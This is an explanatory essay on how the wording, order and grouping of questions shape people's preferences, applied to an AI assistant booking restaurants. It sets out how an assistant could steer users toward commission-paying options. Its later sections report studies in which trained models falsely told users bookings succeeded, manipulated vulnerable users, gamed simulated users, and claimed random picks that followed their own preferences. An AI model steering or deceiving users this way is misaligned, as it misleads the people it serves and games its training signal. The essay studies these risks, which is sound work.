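Options that are no longer available can also affect a choice. In another of their experiments, people first chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or music. For some, giving up a coupon brought $5 more in cash, and for others it brought $15. Everyone then chose between the same new gifts, where giving up a coupon brought $10. Of those who had seen the $5 rate, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 rate. Simonson and Tversky point out that a similar result with computers could be sensible, since shoppers can use earlier prices to judge what counts as a bargain. But people could not learn from the earlier gifts how much they wanted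 a book. An assistant that first suggests a few unsuitable restaurants to gauge the user's taste may therefore change how the user judges the suitable ones.

The best-known effect of this kind is the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. When Simonson and Tversky offered 60 people a small Emerson microwave or a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off, 43% chose the Panasonic. When they added a second Panasonic at only 10% off, the share choosing the Panasonic at 35% off rose to 60%.

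The decoy effect has not replicated well except when options are described with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options people could see, taste or recognise, such as drinks and hotel rooms, and found no decoy effect in any of them. They also failed to reproduce two of Simonson and Tversky's results. They did find the effect when they described every feature with a number. In one test, adding a slightly worse gamble raised the share choosing the better risky gamble from 14% to 28% when the probabilities appeared as percentages, but only from 24% to 26% when a shaded wheel showed them. With televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was a rating out of ten, but not when people saw the pictures.

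These failures concern decoys, so they don't undermine the camera result, which shows a preference for a middle option. They do suggest that the format of an assistant's list matters. Restaurant recommendations with prices and star ratings are close to the numerical descriptions with which Frederick and colleagues could produce the decoy effect. A choice between a "Summary" and a "Detailed" answer is much less like those descriptions, and when the researchers took away the numbers in an earlier experiment and left only verbal descriptions, the decoy no longer had an effect.

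### Which considerations come to mind first

The experiments so far show that answers change but reveal little about how people arrive at them. According to query theory, a memory-based account that Weber and Johnson helped develop, people settle on an answer by asking themselves a series of smaller questions, often without noticing. They usually collect the reasons for one side before turning to the other. Recalling the first set makes the second temporarily harder to recall, so people tend to come up with more reasons for the side they consider first. The task often determines the order. People who have to pick one of three CDs think first about what they like in each, while people who have to reject one think first about what they dislike.

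Weber and Johnson support their account with an experiment by Stephen Hoch, who had people list reasons for and against buying a product and then predict whether they would buy it. Everyone wrote both lists, but those who began with the reasons for buying were more likely to predict a purchase. When Hoch added a delay between the lists and the prediction, the reasons listed last carried more weight instead. An assistant that asks "What would you enjoy about a quiet place?" and "Anything that would put you off it?" might therefore get different decisions by changing the order of the questions or by waiting before it asks for a decision.

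BPS Research Digest's *How framing affects our thought processes* (2010) describes experiments that tested the theory with a politically loaded word. American participants chose between two otherwise identical airline tickets, one of which cost slightly more because it included a charge to pay for reducing carbon dioxide. Some participants read that the charge was a "carbon tax", others that it was a "carbon offset". Democrats chose the more expensive ticket about as often under either name, 62% for the tax and 64% for the offset. Among Republicans, 58% chose it when the charge was called an offset and 26% when it was called a tax.

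While deciding, the participants typed their thoughts one at a time, and afterwards they marked which ticket each thought favoured. The researchers turned the order of the thoughts into a score:

order score = 2 × (median position of thoughts for the cheaper ticket − median position of thoughts for the dearer ticket) / number of thoughts

If someone lists two thoughts for the more expensive ticket and then two for the cheaper one, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The opposite order gives −1. With the word "tax", Democrats had the highest scores, followed by Independents and then Republicans, but with "offset" the parties didn't clearly differ. People who listed more reasons for the more expensive ticket, and listed them earlier, were more likely to choose it. Order and number together accounted for roughly half the variation in choices.

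People might still have made up their minds first and thought of reasons afterwards. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which they told participants which side to consider first. BPS Research Digest reports that, among those who followed the instructions, the word "tax" no longer put Republicans off the more expensive ticket. But 54% of Republicans didn't follow them, and those who did may have been the ones who already minded taxes least, so the evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks.

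The different reactions of Democrats and Republicans also make trouble for anyone who hopes that the effects of wording will cancel out over many users. Swait, Adamowicz and colleagues (2002), in *Context Dependence and Aggregation in Disaggregate Choice Analysis*, start from the usual assumption that a response *B* is a preference *P* plus an error that averages zero. They replace it with a model in which the context of the question, here written *C*, has effects of its own:

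*B* = *P* + *C* + *P* × *C* + *u* × *C* + *u*

Here *u* is random error. The term *C* moves everyone's answers in the same direction. The term *P* × *C* allows the same wording to affect people with different preferences differently, and *u* × *C* allows answers to be more erratic in some contexts than in others. If a wording adds $4 to what every user says they would pay for a quiet restaurant, collecting a thousand answers makes the average more precise but leaves the extra $4 in it. Even this model assumes an underlying preference *P*, which the assistant could recover if it knew enough about the context.

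### When asking changes what people do

Research suggests that a question can also affect what people do later. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein, 1993) compared households that had been asked in a survey whether they planned to buy a car or a personal computer with households that had not. Weber and Johnson report that answering a single question raised later purchases of computers by about a third. Repeated questions made households with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product. Being asked seems able to strengthen a leaning in either direction, provided the person hasn't already decided.

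Later research suggests that this question-behaviour effect is small on average. In an early experiment, students who predicted whether they would vote were then more likely to vote, but Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich (2003) found no clear increase in a larger group of voters. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. This means the average person who answered the question would score higher on the behaviour than about 59% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), who looked only at randomised trials on health, found an effect of 0.09, or about 54%.

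So asking "Do you feel like Thai food on Saturday?" will probably have little effect on where a user eats if they book the table themselves. But when the assistant books, the effect only has to last a few seconds, because the user's answer becomes a reservation before they have had time to forget the wording or reconsider.

### Consistent answers with an arbitrary start

To guard against the effects of wording, an assistant might ask several related questions and check whether the answers agree. Agreement rules out some kinds of random answering, but a person can give a first answer for no good reason and then make all their later answers fit it.

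Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". In one experiment, they played students an unpleasant noise through headphones, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the smallest payment they would accept, this time for real money, to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, so somebody who saw only one group's prices would have thought they reflected a settled dislike of the noise.

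In the dinner example, suppose the assistant first asks one user, "Would you pay $5 more for a quiet place?" and asks another, "Would you pay $30 more?" The first might then value quiet at $6 and live music at $4, and the second might value them at $18 and $12. Both users think quiet is worth one and a half times as much as music. But if the quiet restaurant costs $15 more, the assistant books it only for the second user.

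The starting figure doesn't need to be relevant to influence the answer. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which students said whether they would sell a gamble for more or less than a sum based on the last four digits of their Social Security number. The number influenced the prices they then named, although they denied it. The size of such effects is in dispute. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect that was not statistically significant. That is a good reason to doubt that an irrelevant number usually changes people's prices by much. Even so, answers can be consistent with one another and still depend on the questioner's starting figure.

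People can also come to prefer something because they wrongly believe they chose it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, a failure the researchers call "choice blindness". Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had turned down. In a 2014 follow-up by Johansson and colleagues, participants who saw the same pairs again tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending.

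This complicates Herd's advice, in his comparison with a good employee, to repeat instructions back. If the assistant mishears the user and says, "So you'd like the quiet one, since you want to talk?", a user with only a slight preference may sincerely agree and add another reason. Nothing lasting depended on the photographs, and few people with a shellfish allergy would let an assistant persuade them that they had asked for shellfish. But repeating an answer back is a better check on what a user has already decided than on a preference they have just formed.

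### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott (1996) argued that people have stable preferences, rather than making them up as they go, but need practice, feedback and some incentive to think before their choices reflect them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. He thought people's first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and easily swayed, and that irrelevant details matter less as people learn how the setting works and what they get from each option. In many of the experiments above, people were at that early stage, answering a single questionnaire about something they had never bought or played. The casino patrons in Las Vegas are harder to explain this way because they were used to gambling, although that isn't the same as having practice at putting prices on bets.

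Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, look for a middle position in which people construct preferences when a product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. Their example is parents buying a pushchair. Someone expecting a first child doesn't know whether a heavy pushchair is reassuringly steady or just hard to push, while a parent who has owned a heavy one is sure the next will be light.

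To watch preferences form from scratch, Hoeffler and Ariely also used unpleasant noises, which varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the listener's pay. One group of the 84 students only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. The rest chose which of two noises to hear. Some of them had easy choices, between noises that differed only in the points they earned, while others faced real trade-offs. After 20 rounds, everyone compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, preferences also became more stable when people made a choice and when they chose repeatedly.

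These results support Plott's claim that preferences stabilise with experience, but they don't show that the students discovered preferences they already had. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiment with noises, people also gave orderly answers, but those answers varied with the first sum mentioned. If people are discovering existing preferences, they should reach the same answers whichever question they start from, whereas if they are constructing them, each person may settle on a stable answer that depends on the starting question. Hoeffler and Ariely's finding that choosing itself stabilises preferences fits either explanation.

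Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) helps predict which account will fit a given case. It describes a range of views about what a questioner can find. At one end is the view that people have a well-formed answer to almost any question, so the questioner's task is to ask clearly. At the other is the view that people have only a few basic values and must work out an answer from them during the interview. In between, people have stable views about some aspects of an issue and need help combining them. Fischhoff expected well-formed answers mainly on familiar topics that matter to people, that they have discussed with others, and that have few, easily compared consequences.

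By this standard, a user has a well-formed answer about a friend's shellfish allergy. A user who eats out every week has probably also learned, from good and bad dinners, roughly how much a quiet room matters to them. Plott's view fits that user well. It fits poorly when a user is arranging a first dinner for new colleagues in an unfamiliar city and has to weigh noise, price and the chance that somebody will find the place pretentious. That user has general wishes, such as not embarrassing anyone, and the assistant's questions help determine what those wishes mean for the booking. This is a problem for designers, because people are more likely to want an assistant's help with an unfamiliar dinner like this than with a routine one.

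### Ratings used to train AI models

The same problem arises when developers ask people about a model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, and developers train the model to produce ones that would score well. The conference paper *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many of these ratings may not express preferences at all. Some are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers that people give to be cooperative although they have no opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which still carry some information about what a person cares about.

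In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same person sometimes rated similar items on a 100-point scale. Ratings of similar exchanges in PRISM differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% of pairs differed by that much. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third person rated two descriptions of the same dangerous tampering with a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

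Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, these percentages don't show how common either type is in general. They also relied heavily on the topic to classify each case, and counted a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about. That is plausible for "Hello", but it means the results depend partly on their assumptions about which topics people have real preferences about.

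In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Part of the difference could instead arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better model.

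Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether ratings stay the same over time, under different wordings and in a different order, and whether they fit the person's other answers. These tests would catch many of the effects described above. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests wouldn't catch someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "kind". An arbitrary first answer could also pass the checks on time and fit if the later answers all followed from it. Researchers often also test whether an answer predicts what the person goes on to do, but if asking people about their plans can change what they do, part of that agreement may come from the question.

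## How the order and grouping of questions can decide the outcome

Most of the experiments on wording changed a single question. An assistant helping someone choose a restaurant usually asks several, so it also needs an agenda, meaning an order for the questions and a way of grouping the options in them. The agenda can determine which restaurant the user chooses, even when the user answers every question truthfully and the wording has no effect.

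### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose that, when choosing between two restaurants, a user takes the quieter one unless it costs over $10 more, in which case they take the cheaper one. Three restaurants have a free table: a noisy one at $30 a head, a calmer one at $38 and a very quiet one at $46. The user prefers the $38 restaurant to the $30 one because it is quieter and costs only $8 more, and prefers the $46 restaurant to the $38 one for the same reason. But the $46 restaurant costs $16 more than the $30 one, so the user prefers the $30 one to the $46 one, which makes the preferences circular.

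The assistant asks about two of the restaurants, then compares the winner with the third:

| First question | User picks | Second question | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 or $46? | $46 | $46 or $30? | $30 |
| $30 or $46? | $30 | $30 or $38? | $38 |
| $30 or $38? | $38 | $38 or $46? | $46 |

The restaurant missing from the first question always wins, because the user's answer to that question removes the only restaurant that would have beaten it. The assistant can therefore make any of the three win by leaving it out of the first question. If the assistant asked about all three pairs, it would discover the circle, but it would have no winner and would have to decide which of the user's answers to disregard.

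This doesn't work on a user with coherent preferences, because their favourite wins every question it appears in. To be sure of the result, the assistant has to know that the circle exists. That is enough with three restaurants, because the one it saves for last wins whichever way the circle runs. With four, it also has to know which restaurants beat which. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a fourth restaurant, D, beats A but loses to B and C. D can win only if the assistant asks about B and C first, then brings in A and saves D for last. If it saves D for last but takes the other three in a random order, D wins one time in three.

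Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that real people make circular choices consistently and predictably under certain experimental conditions. In one of his experiments, described in Stanford course notes, people chose between pairs of college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Because the conditions were specially chosen, the experiments don't show how common circular choices are in everyday life.

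A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one friend ranks Thai first, then Italian, then steak. Another ranks Italian first, then steak, then Thai, and a third ranks steak first, then Thai, then Italian. Two of the three prefer Thai to Italian, two prefer Italian to steak, and two prefer steak to Thai. An assistant that polls the friends on two cuisines at a time can determine the winner through the order of its questions. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote. They had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda, which led to their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision.

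### Steering a user whose preferences are coherent

When forty restaurants have a free table, an assistant is more likely to ask "Meat or fish?" or "Casual or smart?" than to go through them in pairs. Each answer rules out a whole group of restaurants, and the order and grouping of the questions can then change the outcome even for a user with perfectly coherent preferences.

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model such a conversation mathematically. Each option has a fixed value to the user, but the user doesn't know these values at the start. A question divides the remaining options into groups. The user can tell how good each group is on average, but not how good each option in it is, and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until the user picks a group with only one option.

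Suppose four restaurants are worth 10, 6, 1 and 1 to the user, and the assistant steers the user toward the one worth 6, perhaps because that restaurant pays a commission. The assistant recommends it and asks, "This one, or one of the others?" The others average (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4, so the user takes the restaurant worth 6. If the assistant had recommended the best restaurant in the same way, the others would have averaged about 2.7, and the user, with the same tastes and answering just as truthfully, would have taken the one worth 10.

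Banchio and colleagues define regret as discovering that a rejected group was better, on average, than anything the user's own choice led to. The user doesn't regret any step in this sense either, because no rejected group had a higher average than the chosen one, and at least one part of the chosen group must be as good as its average. But the user gave up a group worth 4 on average for a restaurant worth 6, and the rejected group included a restaurant worth 10. If they later find out how good that restaurant is, they will have good reason for regret in the ordinary sense.

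The same thing can happen when nobody intends it. Suppose three fish restaurants are worth 10, 1 and 1 to the user, and two steakhouses are worth 6 and 5. The fish restaurants average 4 and the steakhouses 5.5, so if the assistant asks "Meat or fish?", the user picks meat and ends up with the restaurant worth 6. The assistant might then record that the user prefers meat, although the restaurant they would have liked best serves fish.

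### Which options can win

Even an assistant that knows exactly what each option is worth to the user can't steer them to every option. Banchio and colleagues prove that the user's final choice is always worth at least the average of all the initial options. In the four-restaurant example, that average is 4.5, so no series of questions can lead the user to either restaurant worth 1.

To see why, write *v*(*S*) for the average value of a group *S*. If a question divides *S* into parts *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, and |*P*₁| is the number of options in *P*₁, then

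*v*(*S*) = (|*P*₁| × *v*(*P*₁) + … + |*P*ₖ| × *v*(*P*ₖ)) / |*S*|

The average of the whole group is thus a weighted average of the averages of its parts, and a weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The user picks the part with the highest average, so that part is at least as good on average as the group it came from. The same is true after every question. If *S*₀ is the full set of options and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the groups that the user picks in turn, then

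*v*(*S*₀) ≤ *v*(*S*₁) ≤ *v*(*S*₂) ≤ … ≤ value of the final choice

The average can stay the same or rise with each answer but can't fall, so the final choice is worth at least *v*(*S*₀).

Conversely, an assistant that knows the user's values can sell any option worth at least the average of all the options by asking just one question, "This one, or one of the others?" If the option is worth more than the average, the others must average less than it does, so the user accepts it. If it is worth exactly the average, the user is indifferent, and the model breaks ties in the assistant's favor.

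This result protects the user from the worst options, but the protection weakens as bad options are added to the list. Suppose the four restaurants are worth 10, 3, 1 and 1. Their average is 3.75, so the one worth 3 can't win. If the assistant adds two more restaurants worth 1, the average falls to about 2.8 and the restaurant worth 3 can win, although the user would never choose either of the new ones. Simonson and Tversky found that adding a camera to a list could change how people weighed the others. In this model, the added restaurants make the group containing the restaurant worth 10 look worse, but they don't change what the user thinks of that restaurant.

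### What the assistant has to know

Steering is much harder for an assistant that doesn't know how much the user values each option. Suppose four restaurants pay it commissions of $100, $90, $80 and $1 for a large booking. The user values the $1 restaurant at 12, the $90 restaurant at 5 and the other two at nothing. An assistant that knew this could recommend the $90 restaurant straight away, and the user would accept because the other three are worth only 4 on average.

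An assistant that knows only the commissions might start with the restaurant that pays $100. The user turns it down, and the remaining three are worth about 5.7 on average. The $90 restaurant, worth 5, is now below average and can no longer be chosen, so the assistant earns only $1. Each restaurant the user turns down is below average, so removing it raises the average the next one has to reach.

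Starting with the $90 restaurant would have worked for this user but would fail with someone who values the $100 restaurant at 5 and the $1 restaurant at 12. Banchio and colleagues show that every fixed plan of questions does badly with some user. They measure success as the assistant's commission as a share of the most that an assistant with full knowledge could have earned from the same user. In this example, no fixed plan can guarantee a share above 1/90, and the guarantee approaches zero as the lowest commission does.

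The assistant can guarantee itself more by choosing its first recommendation at random. Let *p* be the probability that it starts with a particular restaurant, *π* that restaurant's commission and *m* the lowest commission on the list. In the worst case, only that restaurant and the one paying *m* can win, and the assistant gets *π* only if it starts with the right one. Its expected share of the best possible commission is then

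*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*/*π*

The best policy makes this share equal for all the restaurants it might recommend first. With commissions of $100, $90, $80 and $1, the assistant should start with each of the first three about a third of the time, which guarantees it about 34% of the best possible commission. For *n* options, the guarantee is at least 1/(*n* − 1), and it can be almost that low when one option pays next to nothing and the rest pay equally well. With forty restaurants, the guarantee can therefore be less than 3%.

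In an article for Bocconi University, where he works, Banchio compares a fixed plan to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers take it, and others ignore the waiter and choose for themselves. He sees the result as relevant to calls for full transparency, because a completely predictable algorithm is also fragile. But the fragility is in the assistant's ability to achieve its objective, and users whose aims conflict with that objective might welcome it.

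The figure of 1/(*n* − 1) is the least that a well-designed assistant can achieve when it knows nothing about users' preferences and faces the user who is hardest to steer, so it isn't an upper limit on steering. Real assistants often know a good deal about their users from past bookings, messages and answers to earlier questions. Steering is difficult in this model because the assistant is uncertain about the user, so the more its questions reveal about what the user wants, the more easily it could use later ones to sell something else.

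A user who can leave has some protection. If no option looks as good as booking elsewhere, the user leaves and the assistant earns nothing, so the assistant sometimes has to begin with a list instead of a single recommendation. In the example with commissions, the best policy then begins with three or more choices about a quarter of the time, one of which is the $1 restaurant by itself, and the assistant's guarantee falls from 34% to about 26%.

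Hiding restaurants is a simpler way to steer the user than asking about them. If the user will stay and accept the options shown without question, the assistant does best by showing only the restaurant that pays $100. But hiding restaurants gains the assistant nothing if the user can tell how good the hidden ones are on average and would leave to find them.

### Do people judge a group by its average?

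All these results assume that the user takes the group with the highest average without thinking about the next question. But users have reason to think ahead. When the restaurants are worth 10, 6, 1 and 1, a user who turns down the one worth 6 then chooses among the other three, whose average is 4. They can't end up with less than that average, so they will get the restaurant worth 10, the only one of the three that reaches it. A user who thought ahead would therefore value "one of the others" at more than 4.

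If the user judged each group by its best member, steering would be impossible. The group with the user's favourite in it would always look best, and the favourite would win under every agenda. Many users are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a user gives the best member of a group a weight of *w* and the average a weight of 1 − *w*. The other three restaurants then look better than the one worth 6 if

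4 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w* > 6

which is true when *w* is more than one third. The trick therefore fails with a user who pays even moderate attention to the best thing in a group. It also fails if the user asks "What are the others?" and gets a full and honest description of each one.

Research on shopping suggests that people judge a group of options by more than its average. In *Modeling Choice Among Assortments*, Kahn and Lehmann (1991) assume that people are unsure what they will want later. They propose that people value a group partly for its items and partly for the flexibility it gives them, and support this with two laboratory experiments. *Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments* (2006) discusses a related paradox, in which people prefer a more varied group even when it leaves them with weaker preferences and makes them more likely to put off choosing. Both findings suggest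 that "one of the others" will often look more attractive than the model predicts. But an assistant could also exploit this taste for variety by putting the restaurant it wants to sell in the more varied group.

In *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), Hauser hypothesizes that people who know their options well tend to find the best one in each group and then compare those, while people who don't tend to choose a group first and then look inside it. In his example, a resident of Lexington, Massachusetts, might compare the best Chinese restaurant with the best American one, while a tourist would settle on a cuisine before looking at particular restaurants. Hauser leaves the hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, grouped questions have the most influence over people who don't know their options well, such as someone arranging a dinner in an unfamiliar city.

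### When the grouping matches how people think

Hauser mainly wanted to work out which agendas change a person's choices and which don't. He built on *Preference Trees* (1979) by Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, which uses a model Tversky had called elimination by aspects. In this model, a person picks one attractive feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left.

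Suppose a user is choosing among four restaurants. Two are quiet and two are lively. In each pair, one has good food and the other offers only a free dessert. The user gives quiet a weight of 0.251, lively 0.249, good food 0.499 and the dessert 0.001. With all four restaurants to choose from, the user picks the lively one with the dessert about one time in a thousand. Even when the user thinks of "lively" first, the lively restaurant with good food is still available, and the user almost always picks it.

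Now suppose the assistant first asks, "Would you rather eat at seven or at eight?" At seven, only the quiet restaurant with good food and the lively one with the dessert have free tables. The other two have tables at eight. The user doesn't care about the time, so they pick whichever pair of restaurants is more attractive, and they choose each pair about equally often. If they say seven, the restaurant with the dessert is the only lively one left, and they choose it a quarter of the time. Its overall chance of being chosen rises from one in a thousand to about one in eight, while that of the quiet restaurant with good food falls from 50% to 38%.

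These weights come from an abstract example in Hauser's paper. He proves more generally that, when four options combine two features in this way, pairing the weakest with the strongest always helps the weakest and hurts the strongest. He advised marketing managers with an inferior product to encourage such comparisons.

Other questions make no difference. If the assistant asks "Quiet or lively?" or "Good food or a free dessert?", each restaurant has the same chance of being chosen as when the user sees all four at once. Tversky and Sattath had found that when options form a tree, questions that follow its branches don't affect the choice. Cars, for example, form a tree if they divide into Japanese and American and then into makes and models, with no feature belonging to more than one branch. Hauser extended this result to sets that contain every combination of features, like the four restaurants.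 He also proved that, apart from coincidences in the weights, every other agenda of this kind changes the chances under elimination by aspects.

A sensible rule for an assistant is therefore to group options by features the user cares about and keep similar options together. But this requires knowing how the user sees the options, which is part of what the assistant is trying to find out. The rule also applies only when the user chooses a group first. Hauser knew of no model of choice in which grouping could not affect the outcome when people picked a winner within each group and then compared the winners, as in a knockout tournament.

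The effect of such a tournament can be small. Suppose a user would choose quiet over lively 80% of the time and good food over a dessert 60% of the time, with the same total weight on each pair of features. They pick the quiet restaurant with good food 48% of the time when they see all four restaurants at once. The figure rises to about 50% if the first round compares restaurants that differ only in noise, and falls to about 46% if it compares restaurants that differ only in what they serve. Hauser concludes that people who want to choose well should make the easy comparisons first.

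Hauser's most striking example involves four holidays. One tour company offers Japan with free drinks on the flight, or Japan on another airline. A second company offers the first trip without the drinks, or Hong Kong. Nobody who saw all four options would choose Japan without the drinks, since the same trip is available with them. But if people have to pick a company first, the chance that they end up with this trip can rise from zero to 93%. Hauser points out that this can be reasonable, because someone who books a company in January and a destination in June might want to keep Hong Kong open and later decide on Japan.

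The size of that effect depends heavily on how people compare the companies. The 93% comes from assuming that they consider only what one company offers and the other lacks, which leaves a choice between Hong Kong and some free drinks. If people instead chose a company according to how often they would pick one of its trips from the full list, the same weights would give about 5%. Hauser's results are theorems, so they can't show which of these rules people follow.

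Tversky and Sattath tested their model, and Hauser reports that it fitted choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey. But later experiments that restricted how people could choose gave results that conflicted with it. Glazer, Kahn and Moore (1991), in *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice*, re-examined those results and described a "lone-alternative effect", a bias against a single option when the alternative is a group of options. So questions that follow the branches of a tree may still affect the choice if one branch holds a single option.

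The same bias would make it harder to steer users by asking, "This one, or one of the others?" Suppose the restaurants are worth 10, 6, 1 and 1, and the assistant singles out the one worth 6, which is two points better than the average of the others. If being singled out makes it seem more than two points worse, the user rejects it and goes on to find the restaurant worth 10.

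## What happens when the assistant gains from one answer over another

An assistant that receives a commission from a restaurant has an obvious stake in the user's answer. Developers can also create such a stake by accident. They usually train assistants to finish tasks or earn good ratings, and some answers lead to tasks that are easier to finish.

Suppose 30% of users firmly prefer the quiet restaurant, 30% firmly prefer the noisy one, and 40% say yes to whichever one the assistant offers. If the assistant asks, "Would you pay $15 more each for somewhere quiet?", 70% of users choose the quiet restaurant. If it asks, "Would you put up with some noise to save $15 each?", only 30% choose it. The quiet restaurant takes bookings by phone, and half of the assistant's calls fail. The noisy one has an online form that works 90% of the time. With the first wording, the assistant completes 0.7 ×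 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% of its bookings. With the second, it completes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78%.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so if the score is based on completed bookings, training will favour the second wording. This can happen even if nobody wants users to eat somewhere noisy and the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The records will also look normal, because each completed booking matches what the user said.

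### What models learn from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often said the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?") or asked for more information as if it hadn't yet tried to book. Either would look to the user like an ordinary clarifying question.

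When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to recognise them and behave badly only with them. When a similarly trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, so it can't establish whether the model meant to manipulate anyone.

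The models were small and are now old. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce steering, but not how common steering is in products.

There is some evidence that real users' ratings could have a similar effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users rated real conversations with an AI assistant more favourably than average if they were flagged as potentially disempowering the user. It warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

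Rewarding an assistant for what it learns, instead of for pleasing users, removes some of these incentives but creates others. Deng and colleagues had to stop their agent from earning its reward with vague questions. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, describes agents learning phrasings that get extra hints or more favourable replies from simulated users. When the simulated user was very predictable, the agent's training score kept rising while its real ability fell. More varied simulated users reduced the problem.

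A model can also favour an answer because of its own preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked different leisure activities, then separately asked them to break a user's tie between two activities at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, but usually told the user the pick was random. The bias remained even when the models could use a clock to make a random choice. An assistant asked to break a tie between two restaurants might do the same.

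### A child who asks one parent

An assistant that acts while it is still learning what someone wants can act in ways that change what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem mathematically. The agent has to learn its reward function, *R*, which assigns a score to every possible course of events. A learning process, *ρ*, is a rule that takes a complete history *h* of the agent's actions and observations and gives each reward function a probability, *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

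Their main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so a child who adopts it earns 10, while a child who adopts medicine earns 1. Whether this process is a good way to learn depends on what the child believes the parents would say:

| What the child believes | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | Type of learning process |
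|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. Let an environment *μ* be a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did, which here means what each parent would say if asked. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule *η* gives each environment its own probabilities for the goals, such that

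*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*)

where the sum runs over all environments. When the parents agree, such a rule is easy to find. The goal is whatever they both think, and asking either one reveals it.

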